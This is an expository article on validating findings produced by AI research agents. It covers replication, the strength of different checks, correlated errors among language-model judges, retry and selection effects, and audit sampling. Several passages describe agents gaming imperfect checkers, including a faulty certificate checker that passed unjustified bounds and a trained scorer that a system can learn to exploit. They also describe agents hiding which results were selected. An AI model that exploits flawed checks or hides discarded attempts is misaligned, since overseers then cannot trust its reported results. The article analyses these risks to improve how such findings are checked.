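# Validating machine-generated scientific findings: replication, human review and automated checking

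## What it means to validate a machine-generated finding

A scientific finding is a claim about the world, mathematics or a method that someone offers as new knowledge. A finding is machine-generated if its content came mainly from a learning system, even if people prompted the system, chose among its outputs or edited the result. Many recent ones come from research agents, which are language models (programs that learn from very large amounts of text to read and write it) that run in a loop, use tools to carry out research steps and choose the next step themselves. Validation is the process of deciding whether a finding is correct, new and fit to build on. Problems often start when a finding passes one kind of check and readers assume that it has passed the others.

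### The questions validation must answer

Suppose an agent receives a spreadsheet with the heights of 200 tomato seedlings, half of which grew under a new lamp. The agent finds that the lamp seedlings are 12% taller on average and writes a paper claiming that the lamp raises tomato yields. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the paper has six questions to answer. Is the finding correct, or could something else, such as a heater near the lamp shelf, explain the difference? Does someone else get 12% from the same analysis? Does a new batch of seedlings also show the difference? Has the result already been published? Would growers care about taller seedlings, which may only be spindly? Does the paper claim more than the evidence shows? In this case it does, because the spreadsheet contains heights but no data on yield.

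A yes to one of these questions is weak evidence of a yes to the others. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a partly automated attempt to solve 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The system flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 that were graded, 63 were correct but only 13 were meaningful.

Novelty is hard to establish because nobody can compare a result with literature they cannot read. "New" can only mean that a search of the accessible literature did not find the result, and that verdict may change as more literature becomes accessible. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a system that mined about 51,000 papers for open problems and selected 77 results by automated grading. Experts reviewed fifteen, and one result later turned out to be already known. Importance is harder still to establish, because there is no reference answer to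 check against. The closest substitute is whether other people later use the result or replicate it.

### Reproduction and replication

If a second person runs the agent's script on its spreadsheet and gets 12%, she has reproduced the finding. If she buys seeds and lamps and grows another 200 plants, she is attempting a replication. This usage follows the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), written by a committee that the US National Science Foundation, at the direction of Congress, had asked to define the two terms. Reproduction means getting the same result from the same data, code and methods, while replication means asking the same question again with new data. In many cases, the committee expects reproduced numbers to agree almost to the last digit.

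The difference between reproduction and replication matters because reproduction repeats the original's mistakes. If the lamp shelf stood next to the heater, or someone swapped two column labels, rerunning the script will still return 12%. A replication in another greenhouse might reveal the heater's effect, but only if the new lamp shelf isn't also next to a heater.

Whether a finding can be reproduced also depends on which data the checker starts from. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that independent teams could fully reproduce 58.2% of 64 psychology articles from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. Giving an agent the same prompt again does not reproduce its finding, because the second run may follow different steps and reach a different result. A checker needs the provenance record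 of the original run, which includes the data, code, random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's "random" choices), logs and selection history. Without the selection history, nobody can tell whether the lamp comparison was the only one the agent tried or the fortieth.

Robustness lies between the two. WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* defines it as testing the same question with alternative analyses of the same data. For example, one analyst might drop the seedlings that died, while another counts them as having zero height. Both choices are defensible, and even a successful rerun of the original script would not show how much they matter. In one project, 457 analysts reanalysed the data from 100 published studies in the social and behavioural sciences. UOC's *In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, a university's account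 of the project, reports that the analysts got a different statistical result from the original in 81% of cases, yet 74% of the 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion. The strictest criterion, that all five analysts of a study agree with it, was met by 34% of the studies.

Replications seldom end in a clear pass or fail. The National Academies committee notes that a replication can fail even though nobody made an error (the second grower may have used a different tomato variety, and the lamp may work on only one of them), and that the result may be better described as a degree of agreement. *Evaluation of replication success* (van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás, 2026) studied thirteen methods that a large project had used to judge replications of 274 effects from the social sciences and business research. At typical sample sizes, the methods could not reliably determine whether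 a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite verdict.

The terms "replicability" and "reproducibility" have been used inconsistently. *Reproducibility vs. Replicability* gives definitions from the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, under which an independent group achieves "replicability" by getting the same result with the author's own code and data. *Reproducibility of deep learning in digital pathology whole slide image analysis* gives the association's definitions with the two terms swapped. When a computing paper reports that a result "replicated", it is therefore worth checking whether anyone collected new data.

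### A ladder of checks

Fields test claims in different ways, and some tests are much harder to fool than others. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) arrange these tests on a ladder of eight rungs, ordered by whether passing guarantees that the claim is true and whether a system could pass without earning it. Gusev and Bernal Neira divide them more coarsely, by who or what gives the verdict: fixed rules in a mechanical check, a language model or research agent in agent review, and a person competent in the field in human review. The table combines the two schemes.

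| Check, strongest first | What a pass can settle | What it leaves open | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether that statement is the theorem the paper means | Mechanical |
| Executable test, including a test on held-out data | The program or formula gives right answers on the cases tried | Untried cases; a right number from a wrong mechanism | Mechanical |
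| Physical measurement or simulator | The effect occurs in this apparatus or this simulation | What the reading means; whether the simulation matches the world | Mechanical for the reading, review for its meaning |
| Source grounding | The cited source exists and contains the passage | Whether the passage supports the conclusion | Mechanical for existence, review for support |
| Proxy score, often from a trained model | The output resembles work that scores well | Whether the score tracks the truth | Mostly agent review |
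| Expert judgement | The argument survives a competent reading | Faults below the layer the expert can see | Human review |
| Agreement between agents | Several models reach one verdict | Whether they share a blind spot | Agent review |
| A model's own judgement | The model finds the claim plausible | Nearly everything else | Agent review |

The top rung depends on a proof assistant such as Lean, software in which the author writes a proof as code and a small program checks every step, rejecting false ones however confidently they are presented. The next rung down uses held-out data, which the system did not see while it was building its answer, so memorising the examples does not help. A formula that predicts held-out measurements has passed a real test, but several different formulas may fit the same measurements, and the test cannot show which of them is the law of nature.

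Physical measurement is third on the list, but it is the only check there that brings in new evidence about the world. A proof cannot establish, for example, that seedlings grow faster under a lamp. Measurements still have to be interpreted. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, made dozens of inorganic compounds, and researchers later disputed whether it had identified them correctly.

The order of the middle rungs of the ladder is open to dispute. Ding and colleagues place proxy scores above human experts because experts can be misled. But they also acknowledge that a trained scorer is itself a model, which a system can learn to game and which becomes less accurate on unfamiliar material without warning. An expert looks like the safer judge of unusual claims, which are the ones most worth checking. The bottom two rungs seem rightly placed, because models trained on similar data tend to miss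 the same mistakes, so even a unanimous panel of them may provide little more evidence than a single model.

A field cannot simply choose a stronger check. An agent that predicts the outcome of a clinical trial cannot check its prediction before anyone has run the trial, so its builders make its reasoning easy to inspect instead. A reader can then confirm that the evidence exists, but not that the conclusion is true. A single paper also usually contains claims that have passed checks of different strengths. When an astronomy agent decides where to point a telescope, the follow-up observation tests that decision, but no step in the process tests the agent's interpretation of the resulting spectrum. Ding and colleagues see a recurring fault in such cases, where the best-checked part of a result makes the part beside it seem more credible. Avoiding this requires the tedious work of identifying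 which check each claim in the paper has passed.

### How findings came apart from their checks

Automated discovery is older than language models, and the early systems had checks built in. In the 1980s, programs such as BACON rediscovered physical laws from tables of data. In the 2000s, the robot scientist Adam generated hypotheses about yeast genetics, tested them in an automated laboratory and interpreted the results, keeping a machine-readable record of its hypotheses and their origins. Later systems paired a generator with an automatic scorer. In FunSearch, a language model proposes programs and an evaluator runs and scores each one. This produced better constructions for a problem in combinatorics and better methods for packing items into bins, and AlphaEvolve extended the approach to many problems in algorithms and computer systems. All of these systems were narrow. People had engineered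 Adam's model of the organism, its assays and its hardware in advance, and FunSearch needed someone to formulate the problem and supply an efficient evaluator. Within those limits, wrong ideas usually failed a test before anyone had to review them.

From 2024 on, developers tried to automate the whole research cycle. The AI Scientist proposes ideas, writes and runs code, writes a paper and passes it to another model for review, so the last check before a human reader is of the weakest kind. Its developers documented invented citations and incorrect implementations when it used 2024 models. They selected three papers from a 2025 version and submitted them to a workshop. One scored at the acceptance threshold, and the developers judged that none reached the level of a main conference paper. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, but the change in how findings are checked has lasted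 longer. According to Ding and colleagues, research agents inherited search, memory and self-criticism, which help them explore, but no independent means of checking whether their findings are true.

### More findings than people can check

In the summer of 2026, Gusev and Bernal Neira, who work on optimisation at Purdue University, began assigning groups of ordinary coding agents a scope, sometimes as wide as a whole field. They gave the agents papers, software and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas, fixed problem or evaluator. Most runs used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and the earliest used GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything ran on one machine, on subscriptions that cost 800 dollars a month, and the agents spent much of the time waiting for usage limits to reset.

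Within a few weeks the agents had produced 45 potential papers in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Of these, 22 are complete drafts, nine share one long summary document and 14 exist only as notes. In a sixth area, catalysis, the agents proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments, but no one has carried any of them out. The drafts and programme documents come to 1,699 pages.

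The agents' instructions required a fresh agent, with no memory of the work, to review every result, and the agents proved some results in Lean. In one case, the agents had built a pipeline that computes bounds for optimisation problems and issues certificates that a separate program can check. They reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, but a later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had been accepting steps it should have rejected. After repairs and a rerun of the old records, 188 bounds remained certified, and a new campaign brought the total to 203. None of the withdrawn bounds turned out to be false, but their certificates had not justified them, and the mechanical check missed this because the fault was in the checking program itself.

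The two researchers have found no major scientific error in the part they have read, but they note that this does not establish how much of the unread part is sound. They have not yet compared the Lean statements with what the drafts claim. They estimate that the remaining work will take about 160 working days, or more than seven months for one person, assuming three working days for each of the 53 items. They call this estimate rough and think it is more likely too low than too high, since three days is short for a careful check of a full paper.

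The imbalance does not depend on that assumption. At one day per item, checking would still take one person more than ten working weeks, compared with a few weeks of unattended production. At ten days per item, it would take over two years. Journals rely on authors to check their own work before reviewers see it, but here the authors have not finished checking. One person cannot check everything the agents write, so somebody has to decide which claims can be accepted after an automated check and which need a human reader or a laboratory test.

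## How much a passed check should raise confidence

Anyone who accepts a claim because it passed an automated check is assuming that most claims that pass are true. Whether that assumption holds depends on both the accuracy of the check and the proportion of claims that were true before checking.

### Why a good check can pass so many false findings

Suppose agents produce 1,000 findings, 200 of them true, and an automated reviewer passes 90% of the true findings and 20% of the false ones. It passes 180 true findings and 160 false ones, so only 53% of the findings it passes are true, even though it classifies 820 of the 1,000 correctly. The share is this low because false findings are four times as common as true ones.

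The general formula needs three quantities. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of findings that are true before the check, s the share of true findings that pass, and f the false-pass rate, which is the share of false findings that pass. Then:

share of passed findings that are true = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

In the example, bs is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and (1 − b)f is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the share is 0.18 / 0.34, or about 53%. Odds are sometimes easier to work with. The starting odds are 0.25, since there is one true finding for every four false ones. Passing the check multiplies the odds by s / f, here 4.5, which gives new odds of 1.125, again a probability of about 53%.

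The chance that a passed finding is true depends heavily on the base rate, the share of findings that were true before checking. Suppose a reviewer passes 90% of true findings and 20% of false ones. If the base rate is 20%, 53% of the findings it passes will be true. That figure rises to 82% if the base rate is 50% and falls to 19% if it is 5%. A reviewer's passes may therefore be less reliable for bold hypotheses than for routine extensions of known results, even if the reviewer is equally accurate on both. At the 20% base rate, lowering the false-pass rate helps more than raising the pass rate for true findings. Passing every true finding would raise the share from 53% to only 56%, while passing 5% of false findings instead of 20% would raise it to 82%.

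In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis applied this calculation to tests of statistical significance. Here the false-pass rate f is the significance threshold researchers choose, usually 5%, and s is the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Instead of b he used R, the ratio of true to false relationships among those a field tests. A significant result is then more likely true than false only if sR is larger than f. If a field tests one true relationship for every 20 false ones, with a power of 50%, sR is 0.025 and f is 0.05, so two thirds of its significant results are false. Critics disputed his guesses about how many tested claims are true and how biased typical studies are. The formula holds without those guesses, but the claim in the title depends on them.

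The base rate for machine-generated findings is usually unknown. In the attempt on Erdős's problems, about 32% of the graded solutions were correct. That is the share of passed findings that are true, which is what a reader wants to know, but only for one system on one set of problems.

### What a second check adds

A second reviewer could check the 340 passed findings again. If this reviewer has the same error rates as the first but makes mistakes independently, it passes 162 of the 180 true findings and 32 of the 160 false ones, so 84% of the findings that pass both checks are true. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it passes all 340 and the share stays at 53%.

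Real pairs of reviewers fall in between. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if one reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always err together. Two reviewers who each pass a share f of the false findings will both pass a share f² + rf(1 − f). If f is 0.2 and r is 0.44, as measured for a panel of language models, both reviewers pass 11% of the 800 false findings, compared with 4% if their errors were unrelated. The table shows how many of the 340 findings pass various second checks, assuming that r is the same for true and false findings.

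| Second check | True findings left | False findings left | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates, same mistakes | 180 | 160 | 53% |
| Same rates, errors correlated at 0.44 | 170 | 88 | 66% |
| Weaker (passes 70% of true, 30% of false), independent errors | 126 | 48 | 72% |
| Same rates, independent errors | 162 | 32 | 84% |

The weaker reviewer raises the share of true findings more than the better reviewer, whose errors are correlated. But it also rejects 54 true findings, compared with 10 for the better reviewer, so which is preferable depends on whether a missed discovery is worse than a false one.

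Even unrelated reviewers can make the same mistakes, because some errors are hard to spot. Suppose that half of 800 false findings contain obvious errors and half contain subtle ones, and that each reviewer passes 5% of the first group and 35% of the second. Each reviewer still passes 20% overall, but both will pass 50 of the same false findings, nearly all with subtle errors, instead of the 32 expected if every false finding were equally likely to pass.

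### How many votes a panel is worth

Larger panels have the same problem. Averaging n independent votes divides their variance (a measure of how much chance moves the result) by n. If the voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel is then as noisy as a smaller panel of independent voters, whose size is the effective number of votes:

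effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine reviewers with r = 0.44 are equivalent to about two independent reviewers (9 / 4.52). Adding more barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r, which is about 2.3 here.

That value of r comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main experiment, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models worth 2.2 votes. On 1,000 items from RewardBench, a test in which a judge picks the better of two responses, the correlation was 0.44 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

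The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Kohli simulated a panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors, and its majority was right on about 94%. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent voters would have been wrong on roughly 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

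Some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings, since people often disagree about such sentences, but this cannot explain all of them. The panel was worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and the RewardBench items have fixed right answers. Shared difficulty also explained little of the shortfall, although the simulation measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, which may not match what is hard for models. By a rough estimate, ten people answering the same questions would have been worth four to six votes.

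Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. Errors had a correlation of about 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most strongly correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Among more sophisticated ways of weighting the votes, those that worked reliably recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

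Newer and better models seem to share more of their remaining errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges on 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their combined votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Each model got only about 32 pairs wrong, so the correlation estimate is imprecise, but even at the low end of the 95% interval, 0.42, the three would be equivalent to fewer than two independent judges.

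The same experiment included a panel of ten judges, made from five small downloadable (open-weight) models with two prompts each, which provided about 3.5 effective votes. The small models' errors were almost uncorrelated with those of the large models (0.07), and adding five small judges to six large ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the majority of this mixed panel was right less often (91.5%) than the majority of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone (93.3%). The number of effective votes measures how much noise averaging removes, not how often the majority is right, and Hossain and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

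*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results across hundreds of models, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Some agreement above 33% is to be expected, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But the agreement was higher for pairs of accurate models, even after allowing for developer and size, and plausible wrong options alone do not obviously explain that.

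Kim and colleagues also had some of the models grade the others. A grader tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same wrong answer. The effect was strongest for models from the grader's own developer. So f depends on whose work the reviewer is reading as well as on the reviewer, and a false-pass rate measured on human papers may be too low for papers by a model related to the reviewer.

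In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify that model, because the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, so a vote had no correct answer to select on those questions.

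All of these experiments used short questions with known answers. None measured how often two models miss the same flaw in a long proof or an experimental design, and Kohli cautions that the correlation may differ for open-ended work. Gusev and Bernal Neira used agents running one company's model to check work done with another company's model, and they expect this to reduce shared errors but not remove them. Judging by the correlations above, the reduction could be small. A rerun of the code or a new measurement is less likely than a second model to fail for the same reasons as the first model.

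### Retrying until something passes

The calculations so far give each finding one attempt, but research agents usually get more. When a reviewer rejects a draft, the agent revises it and submits it again. If the claim is false and each new version has a separate 20% chance of passing, the chance that ten versions all fail is 0.8 multiplied by itself ten times, or 11%. The other 89% of the time, the false claim gets through. For k independent attempts:

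false-pass rate after k attempts = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Almost every true finding also passes within ten attempts, so 200 true findings and 714 false ones pass. Only 22% of the findings that pass are true, compared with 20% of the original 1,000.

Revising after a failed check improves the work when the reviewer's objection leads the agent to the actual mistake, but a revision can also remove the objection and leave the mistake. Gusev and Bernal Neira had five fresh agents review each stage of a draft and repeated the cycle until no major issue remained, and either could happen in such a loop. The risk depends on how correlated the reviewers' errors are. Suppose a flaw remains through ten rounds, each reviewer has a 20% false-pass rate, and errors in one round are independent of errors in the others. The flaw gets past all five reviewers in at least one round about 0.3% of the time if they err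 independently of one another, compared with about 89% if they always err together.

Retrying has a different effect when each attempt produces a new answer to the same problem, because the new answer may be right. It does not change the chance that an accepted answer to a given problem is correct, but it raises the share of hard problems among those with an accepted answer. Suppose a model solves 100 easy problems on 90% of its attempts and 100 hard ones on 1%, with the same check as before. After one attempt at each problem, the check has accepted about 104 answers, of which 79% are right. If the model keeps trying until all 200 problems have an accepted answer, only 51% are right, because most of the later acceptances are wrong answers to hard problems.

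In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, write many programs for each task. They accepted programs that passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger hidden set on them. Among the accepted programs, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For several weaker models, even unlimited retries could not match the accuracy of GPT-4o's first attempt. In a second experiment, with four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, and the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so the exact figures are out of date, but there is still a ceiling on the accuracy that retries can reach for any generator whose checker sometimes passes wrong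 answers.

*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) contrasts such tests with proof checkers, which are more thorough. A proof checker with a false-pass rate of exactly zero remains reliable however many times agents retry, though only for the formal statement it checks. But a checker that wrongly accepts even one bad attempt in 1,000 has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 1,000 independent bad attempts. If the checker has a systematic fault, as the certificate checker in the Purdue runs did, agents may find it unintentionally while searching for anything the checker accepts.

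### Selection that nobody reports

Choosing among many results without saying so has the same effect as retrying. Suppose the lamp in the tomato seedling example does nothing. The agent compares the two groups on 40 unrelated measures, such as height, leaf count and stem width, and tests each at the 5% threshold. The chance that at least one comparison is significant is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%. If the paper reports only that comparison, the reader will assume a false-pass rate of 5%.

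This can happen without anyone cheating. The agent may discard failed runs to keep its notes tidy, or a person may ask for "the most promising result" from a folder of a hundred. Ioannidis gave the same expression for several teams that independently test the same relationship. Each team runs one honest test, but if journals publish only the significant results, readers see results selected from many attempts.

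Disclosing the number of comparisons mostly fixes this problem. If readers know there were 40, they can divide the 5% threshold by 40 and ask for significance at 0.125%, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. They can also ask for a test that is chosen before anyone sees the data and run on new seedlings. But they can't correct for a number they don't know. Of the 24 systems for automated research that Ding and colleagues examined, 38% released random seeds or execution traces. Outsiders would therefore often struggle to detect undisclosed selection, though the figure doesn't measure how often it happens.

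### Auditing a random sample

For most machine-generated findings, b, f and r are unknown, but experts can estimate how many accepted findings are wrong without them. They can draw a random sample of the accepted findings, check it thoroughly and count the errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira propose doing this for agent review, much as factories inspect a few items from a batch too large to inspect in full. In the running example, a random sample of 100 of the 340 passed findings would contain about 47 false ones, too many to keep trusting the reviewer.

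If the experts check a sample of 100 findings and all are correct, the true error rate, p, might still be above zero, because the sample could have missed the errors by chance. If p is 3% or more, the probability of finding no errors in the sample is at most 0.97^100, or just under 5%. Statisticians therefore call 3% the 95% upper bound on p. For a sample of m findings with no errors, the bound is about 3 / m. One error in 100 findings raises the bound to 4.7%, and two raise it to 6.2%. If the 100 findings come from a batch of only 340 and all are correct, the bound falls to 2.4%, because the experts have checked a large share of the batch.

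The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the batch, so audits save the most work when there are very many findings. A clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 1% whether the batch holds ten thousand findings or ten million. An audit saves no work on small batches of long papers. At the three working days per item that Gusev and Bernal Neira assumed, auditing 100 papers would take 300 working days, and their whole collection has only 53 items. Auditing single claims rather than papers would take less time, but claims in the same paper often rest on the same lemma or dataset, so their errors come in clusters. Under the formula for effective votes, a hundred claims drawn evenly from ten papers, with a correlation of 0.3 within papers, count as about 27 independent claims, so a clean result gives a bound of roughly 10%.

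An audit of accepted findings cannot detect true findings that the reviewer rejected. In the running example, 20 of the 660 rejected findings are true, and detecting this kind of error requires a second random sample, drawn from the rejected findings.

### Deciding when to stop

Checking a fixed 100 findings is wasteful if the first ten already contain four errors. At a true error rate of 5%, four or more errors in ten would occur in only about one in a thousand samples. But an auditor who looks at results as they come in and stops when the answer seems clear, without a plan set in advance, gives the findings repeated chances to pass. Suppose the findings pass if a sample of 100 contains no errors, and the auditor may draw another sample after a failure. With a true error rate of 3%, a single sample has no errors about 5% of the time, but at least one of five samples has none 22% of the time.

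A sequential design allows early stopping and accounts for it in advance. *Sequential Audit Sampling with Statistical Guarantees* (Kato and Nakagawa, 2026) develops one for financial audits, where there are also too many records to read. The auditor sets a tolerable error rate, a margin around it within which either verdict is acceptable, and the largest acceptable chances of passing a bad batch and of rejecting a good one. These choices determine an upper and a lower limit for the share of errors at each stage of the audit. The auditor checks randomly chosen items one at a time, rejects the batch if the share of errors rises above the upper limit, and accepts it if the share falls below the lower one. Otherwise the auditor keeps sampling, if necessary until every item is checked. The limits are far apart at first and allow for the many chances to stop, so the overall risk of a wrong verdict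 stays within what the auditor chose.

Sequential tests, which can stop early, are not new. Lai studied them for batches of goods and for election forecasts in *Sequential Tests for Hypergeometric Distributions*. In *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), which concerns checks on privacy guarantees, a sequential test needed moderately more data than a fixed test of equal power and well-chosen size. That comparison favors the fixed test, because choosing its size well requires knowing roughly what the audit will find. For agent review, where the error rate could be 1% or 40%, the option of stopping early seems worth the extra samples.

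### When the bound fails

The 3% bound requires a random sample. Experts prefer to read what interests them or what they can follow, and errors may be more common in the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major error in the drafts they had read, but this would give a bound only if those drafts had been chosen at random. Items in a random sample need not have been equally likely to be selected. In *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023), the auditor may use an AI system's predictions to give some transactions a higher chance of selection. The estimate remains valid because the auditor knows each transaction's chance of selection and adjusts for it.

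A bound also applies only to the batch that the sample came from. If the developer updates the model, or the agents move from optimisation to catalysis, the old audit does not cover the new results. The same paper on financial audits notes that AI auditors' good accuracy on past companies does not certify their accuracy on a new company or a new year. Within a batch, the rules have to be in place before the results come in. The guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) hold only if nobody adjusts the system in response to the audited items. A team that changes its reviewer after each audit therefore needs new items for the next one.

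Those guarantees also hold only if the auditors never make a mistake, which is the hardest condition to meet. If auditors catch only half of the errors, a clean sample of 100 findings bounds the error rate at 6% instead of 3%, and if they catch a quarter, at 12%. Experiments with planted errors suggest that human reviewers miss many of them. Auditors may also catch fewer errors than usual in accepted findings, because an earlier reviewer has already missed those errors. Suppose the auditor is another language model that normally catches 80% of false findings, and its errors have a correlation of 0.44 with the first reviewer's. It will catch only 45% of the false findings that the first reviewer passed, and the bound after a clean sample rises to about 7%. If the two models always make the same mistakes, every sample will be clean, whatever the true error rate.

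## Arguments for and against letting machines validate science

An audit can show how often an automated reviewer passes wrong findings, but not whether a low error rate is enough to let the reviewer replace people. Some researchers think it is, while others think validation also needs someone who understands the finding, or someone who will take responsibility for it if it turns out to be wrong.

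### Trust as a measured record

Gusev and Bernal Neira argue for letting machines validate some findings. They reason that whether a finding is correct, new and useful does not depend on who or what produced it, and that a reviewer, human or machine, deserves trust if its verdicts are usually right. An audit can measure this for an agent as well as for a person. If audits show that agents judge some kind of finding at least as well as experts do, a field can accept such findings without an expert reading each one. The audits must use the field's own findings and the current model, and if a later audit goes badly, the field returns to human judgement.

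On this view, machine validation should be compared with human review as it actually works. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Referees spent years on a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but could not certify it. Human reviewers are independent of the author and have reputations to lose. A model from another developer can also provide some independence, though correlated errors limit how much, and a measured error rate is a firmer basis for trust than a reputation, which people rarely check.

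None of this shows that agents have reached the standard. In the two researchers' own runs, agents found every known error before a person looked. But no person reviewed the same material independently, so people might have found more. The researchers expect agents to match most human reviewers in certain theoretical fields soon, if they don't already, but say someone has to measure this.

A good average can also hide a bad record on the claims that matter most. Suppose 95% of the claims an agent accepts are routine and 1% of those are wrong, while the other 5% are unusual and 40% of those are wrong. The error rate across all accepted claims would be about 3%. Auditing the unusual claims separately would reveal the problem, but somebody would have to suspect in advance that they are different, and a random sample of 100 accepted claims would include only about five of them. Judgements of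 importance are harder to audit because evidence such as later use or replication takes years to appear, and by then the model that made them will probably be obsolete. The argument from measured records is therefore most convincing for claims that someone can settle soon, such as a calculation or a proof.

### Reliable for what?

A checker can have an accurate record and still mislead people who use it for something else. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Lee (2026) discusses a mistake that philosophers of science call inference by false ascent. People take a measure built for a specific purpose, redescribe it as a measure of something more abstract, and then use it for a different purpose that the abstract description seems to cover. The journal impact factor, for example, began as a way to help librarians choose which journals to buy. Some people came to treat it as a measure of "scientific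 impact", and then used it to judge individual articles and authors.

Lee's main example is a group of machine learning models that Yang, Youyou and Uzzi published in 2020 to predict whether a study will replicate. They trained the models on 96 psychology studies and tested them on 317 other studies, where the models were right 65% to 78% of the time. Across five other replication projects, prediction markets and surveys were right about half the time. The training data labelled each study as replicated or not according to the replication team's own judgement. The teams seem to have based this mostly on whether the new result was statistically significant in the same direction as the original.

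That standard makes sense for judging whether a repeat gives the same result, but it is a poor guide to whether the original claim is true, because a small replication can find an effect of the same size and still miss significance. In the project that supplied the training data, the teams judged that 39% of the studies had replicated, but 68% showed a significant effect in the original direction once the old and new data were combined. If both percentages cover the same studies, even a model that predicted the teams' judgements perfectly would mark at least 29 of every 100 studies as failures although the combined data support them. Yang and colleagues nevertheless presented their models as a way to improve "confidence in findings".

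Lee thinks AI tools are especially prone to this mistake. Researchers disagree about how to measure qualities such as replicability, and it is easy to reuse a model's scores in a different setting. Training also requires a lot of data, so developers are tempted to choose the most widely available measure. Yang and colleagues chose the teams' judgement partly because every replication study reported it.

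She proposes a norm, Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities should scrutinise what an evaluation tool is for and how reliable it is for that purpose. To handle disagreements, she draws on the philosopher Helen Longino, who argued that a scientific community needs public venues for criticism, a duty to respond to it, shared standards and diverse perspectives.

Someone who trusts measured records can accept most of this. Lee grants that there is no fallacy if the tool is also reliable for its second purpose, so one remedy is to audit it again for that purpose. But an audit can't establish which measure of success to use. Lee imagines replication teams who refuse to combine old and new data because journals prefer significant results, which biases the original studies. Their critics could accept the same evidence and still want to combine the data. More figures on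 the tool's accuracy would not settle that dispute, and Lee does not claim that her norm always would. Following it also takes time from the experts whose shortage made the tool attractive.

### Acceptance as a social process

In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal verifications of computer programs would never play the role in computing that proofs play in mathematics. As Kallel and El Louadi (2026) summarise their reasoning in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, mathematicians come to rely on a theorem because many people read, doubt, simplify, teach and use it, but formal verifications are too long and mechanical for anyone to read, so they never go through this process and cannot earn the same trust. A *Letter to the Editor* in the journal that published the 1979 paper objected that De Millo, Lipton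 and Perlis offered a false choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and its most naive supporters.

The fact that nobody has read a machine-checked proof is a weak reason to distrust it, because a proof checker examines every line, which human readers don't always do. The generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010, and researchers used it widely for thirteen years before someone found a gap in its proof. A new proof now exists, and checking it in Lean, a proof checker, exposed further small imprecisions.

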